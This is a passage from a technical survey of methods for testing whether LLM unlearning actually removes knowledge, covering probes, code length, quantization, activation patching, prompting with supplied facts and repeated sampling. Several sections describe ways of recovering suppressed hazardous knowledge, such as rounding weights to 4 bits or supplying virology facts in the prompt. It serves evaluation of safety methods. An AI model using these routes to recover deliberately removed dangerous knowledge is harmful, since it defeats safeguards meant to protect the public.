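where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $p_i$ is the probability that the probe trained on those $t_i$ labels gives to label $y_j$ after seeing activation $h_j$. If the activations follow a clear rule, the probe learns it from a few examples and the code is short. A probe that has to memorize keeps making expensive mistakes. The code length therefore measures the speed of learning, much as a retraining curve does.

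For one layer of ELMo, a probe scored 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on random labels, but the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. In the layer below, the probe scored 93.7% on parts of speech and 96.3% on random labels, yet the code for the random labels was still longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. Accuracy alone would have suggested that this layer represented random labels better than parts of speech.

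Code length also makes it less important to choose the right probe size. Voita and Titov found that code length was stable across ten probe settings, whereas accuracy was not.

#### Choosing the right control

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks don't resemble natural language, because the ideal probe for one is a pure memorizer. A control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, while in ordinary English the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The control task and the linguistic task it is compared with then differ in more than whether the activations contain the answer.

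In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although another check had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the conflict to the mistaken assumption that activations contain nothing that helps with random labels. Activations identify the word, which helps a probe that has to memorize one label per word.

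Researchers can avoid much of this argument by training the same probe on an ablated model and a filtered one, since whatever the probe learns by itself, it should learn in both cases. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) shows why this comparison is needed, using image classifiers that sorted photographs into ten classes. A linear probe recognized the class to be forgotten 98.2% of the time in the original model and 45.1% of the time in a model retrained without that class, still far above the 10% expected from guessing. General knowledge of shapes and colors was evidently enough to identify many of the images. Without the retrained model for comparison, a researcher who got 45.1% after unlearning might take it as proof that the method had left nearly half the knowledge behind.

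A low probe score is weaker evidence, because the information may still be there in a form that this probe can't detect.

#### Probes that write answers

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to write out answers instead of choosing labels. For each layer of an unlearned model, they copied the weights that normally turn the last layer's activations into scores for words. They trained each copy on 80% of the forget questions to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's activations, then tested it on the other 20%.

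Across three sets of questions, probes on the models' layers generally recovered more of the forgotten material than the models' outputs did. One question was about the year a television presenter had hosted a stag party, which was 2005. After unlearning with a method called NPO, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 2004, but a probe on one of its later layers still gave 2005.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why this can happen. Adding the same number $k$ to every word's score leaves the probabilities unchanged:

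$$\frac{e^{z_w + k}}{\sum_v e^{z_v + k}} = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

If a fact affects the activations only in a direction that raises or lowers every token's score by the same amount, it doesn't change the output probabilities or the loss. A probe with different weights can still detect the fact.

The strength of this evidence varies between the question sets. One set has 400 questions about 20 fictitious authors, so what a probe learns about an author from the training questions may help it on the test questions. The news questions are probably more independent, but there are only 100, which leaves 20 for testing. The main results compare unlearned models with the original model, but a model never trained on the forget text would show how accurate the probes can be without any stored knowledge.

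### Rounding off the weights

Developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, a process called quantization. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that this can bring back knowledge that an unlearning method seemed to have removed.

*QUAIL* (2026) explains the effect. If the smallest weight is $a$ and the largest is $b$, storing the weights with $N$ bits divides the range between them into $2^N$ equal steps of width $\Delta$. Each weight $w$ then moves to the nearest step:

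$$\hat{w} = a + k\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \frac{b - a}{2^N}$$

where $k$ is the whole number closest to $(w - a)/\Delta$.

Suppose that the weights lie between −1 and 1, and that unlearning changes one of them from 0.300 to 0.310:

| Precision | Spacing $\Delta$ | Original weight after rounding | Unlearned weight after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.0078 | 0.297 | 0.313 |
| 4 bits | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

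Rounding a weight to 4 bits can erase the change that unlearning made to it. If this happens to most of the weights, the unlearned model becomes almost identical to a rounded copy of the original, including in its knowledge of the subject it was trained to forget.

A recovery of this kind is convincing because rounding, unlike retraining, cannot teach the model anything about viruses, so the knowledge must have been in the weights. Failure to recover the knowledge is much weaker evidence that it was removed. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* found that a higher learning rate during unlearning showed promise in preventing recovery because it moves the weights further, though it can also make the model worse in general. Even a large change to the weights can suppress knowledge without removing it.

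*KUDA* (2026) tested its own unlearning method by unlearning models at 16-bit precision and then rounding them to 8 and 4 bits. Some scores fluctuated at 4 bits, but the forgotten knowledge did not consistently return on either WMDP or a set of news and book passages. The 4-bit models also lost some general ability, which could have hidden a small recovery.

The test has little to offer for modules, because rounding the remaining weights cannot restore a deleted one.

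### Tracing a fact through the network

Researchers also try to find where a model stores a fact. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) mentions two techniques for isolating the weights responsible for recalling it. Researchers can edit selected weights, or copy an activation from one run of the model into another (activation patching), and see whether the model's answer changes.

Unlike a probe, patching tests whether the model's own later layers can use the copied activation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* applied patching to models that can reason step by step or answer immediately, copying single activations from the step-by-step run into the immediate one. On average, only 17% of the activations produced the right answer in an 8-billion-parameter model, and 28% in a 7-billion-parameter model.

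A researcher could apply this to a module by running GRAM with its virology module on, copying one activation, and inserting it into a run with the module off. If "capsid" became likely again, the core's later layers could still turn that activation into the word. The module may have supplied the fact, though, so this would not show that the core had stored it. If "capsid" stayed unlikely, that would show only that this activation was not enough. A filtered model would be little help as a reference here, because separately trained networks represent the same information differently, so their activations are not interchangeable.

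### Facts in the prompt

A model may be able to reason about facts that it never stored. Shumailov and colleagues argued in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that anyone can therefore get around knowledge removal by supplying the missing information in the prompt. Models trained on filtered data have this weakness, and Shilov and colleagues expect models trained with SGTM to share it.

A question about invented facts tests a model's ability to reason rather than its stored knowledge. For example, a prompt might describe an invented virus and ask which of three invented drugs would stop it from copying itself. The answer can't be in the weights, so a correct answer shows that the model can understand the description and draw the right conclusion. It doesn't show that the ablation failed, because a filtered model may also answer correctly.

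If the ablated model consistently did better than the filtered one when given the same description, it might have kept some background in virology, though it might also just be better at reasoning. If both did badly while the full-data baseline did well, the baseline had learned more from the removed text than the description could replace. A developer needs this result as well as the loss, because a malicious user may already have the relevant papers and only want help understanding them.

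### Latent ability

Other research tries to measure latent ability, meaning what a model could do with suitable help. Roland and colleagues cite Donoway and colleagues (2025) and Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) on the difference between absent and suppressed abilities. Researchers in this area try to draw out an ability with better instructions, worked examples or short training runs. The less help a model needs, the more likely it is that it already had the ability.

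Any help a model gets during a test should be too small to contain the knowledge being tested. Ye and colleagues give an example with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They searched the data for the names of people, places and other entities, and wrote four-option questions about some that appeared exactly once. The model with 7 billion parameters answered 53.6% of these correctly, and 63.3% when the prompt included five example questions. The examples illustrated the task but didn't provide the answers, so the model must have had some knowledge that it hadn't been using.

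On questions about news from after the model's training, the same kind of help raised the score only from 33.9% to 35.7%. This is the expected pattern if examples help a model use what it knows but don't add facts. However, the news questions were harder than average because the researchers had excluded any that one of their models could answer without seeing the options.

The corresponding test for an ablated model would compare its improvement with the filtered model's. If five examples raised the ablated model's virology score by ten points and the filtered model's by two, the ablated model would probably have kept some knowledge of virology.

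### When two tests disagree

On facts that appeared just once in its training data, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's accuracy was only 53.6% without examples in the prompt. A linear probe using the model's activations scored 84.3% at separating correct from incorrect answers. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model had stored the facts but often failed to retrieve them.

Ye and colleagues compare ranks because the two percentages are on different scales. Among 24 combinations of model size, prompt and type of fact, this one ranked 9th on the probe and 23rd on accuracy. The improvement with five examples supports their explanation. But the same kind of probe scored between 61% and 64% on news the model had never seen, so part of any probe score comes from something other than stored facts. A failed probe also can't prove that training erased a fact from the weights, although Ye and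 colleagues treat a wrong answer with weak internal signals as proof of this.

Test results differ more sharply for RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations at one layer. On WMDP's biology questions, a model treated with RMU scored 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while models treated with two other methods scored 41.6% and 42.5%. RMU had also done well in earlier tests with linear probes. But when Reisizadeh and colleagues trained their probes to write out the answers, the probes recovered more from the RMU model's activations than from those of the other models.

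They attribute this to what each test requires. A model can fail a multiple-choice question just by ranking a few options wrongly at a single position in the text. The earlier linear probes also answered multiple-choice questions, so they had the same limitation. The new probe's complexity probably doesn't explain the difference, because, like the earlier probes, it is a single table of weights applied to one layer. Overlap between training and test questions could have raised the new probe's scores, but it would have done so for all the methods, not only RMU.

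The results can also depend on how many answers researchers collect. Reisizadeh and colleagues applied several tests to the model that had trained on the news articles, before and after unlearning with NPO:

| Test | Original model | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing an article word for word | 56.3 | 0.3 |
| Answering questions about the articles | 63.7 | 41.3 |
| Leakage over 64 sampled answers | 96.4 | 90.9 |

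NPO removed almost everything according to the first test but almost nothing according to the last. The first two rows differ because a model can forget the wording of an article and still know what happened in it. The gains claimed in the paper's text for the researchers' own method are larger than those in its results tables, so small differences in these tables deserve some caution.

The third row differs from the second because a model can still retain an answer that it rarely gives. If the right answer has a probability of 0.05, a single sample will usually be wrong, but there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 samples will be right. The loss on that answer would be 3.0 nats, which is high but far below the 10.8 nats from guessing at random over a whole vocabulary. However, repeated sampling can also produce the right answer by chance. A model that retained only the 20-year period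 in which an event happened, and guessed the year at random, would have the same 96% chance of naming the right year at least once.
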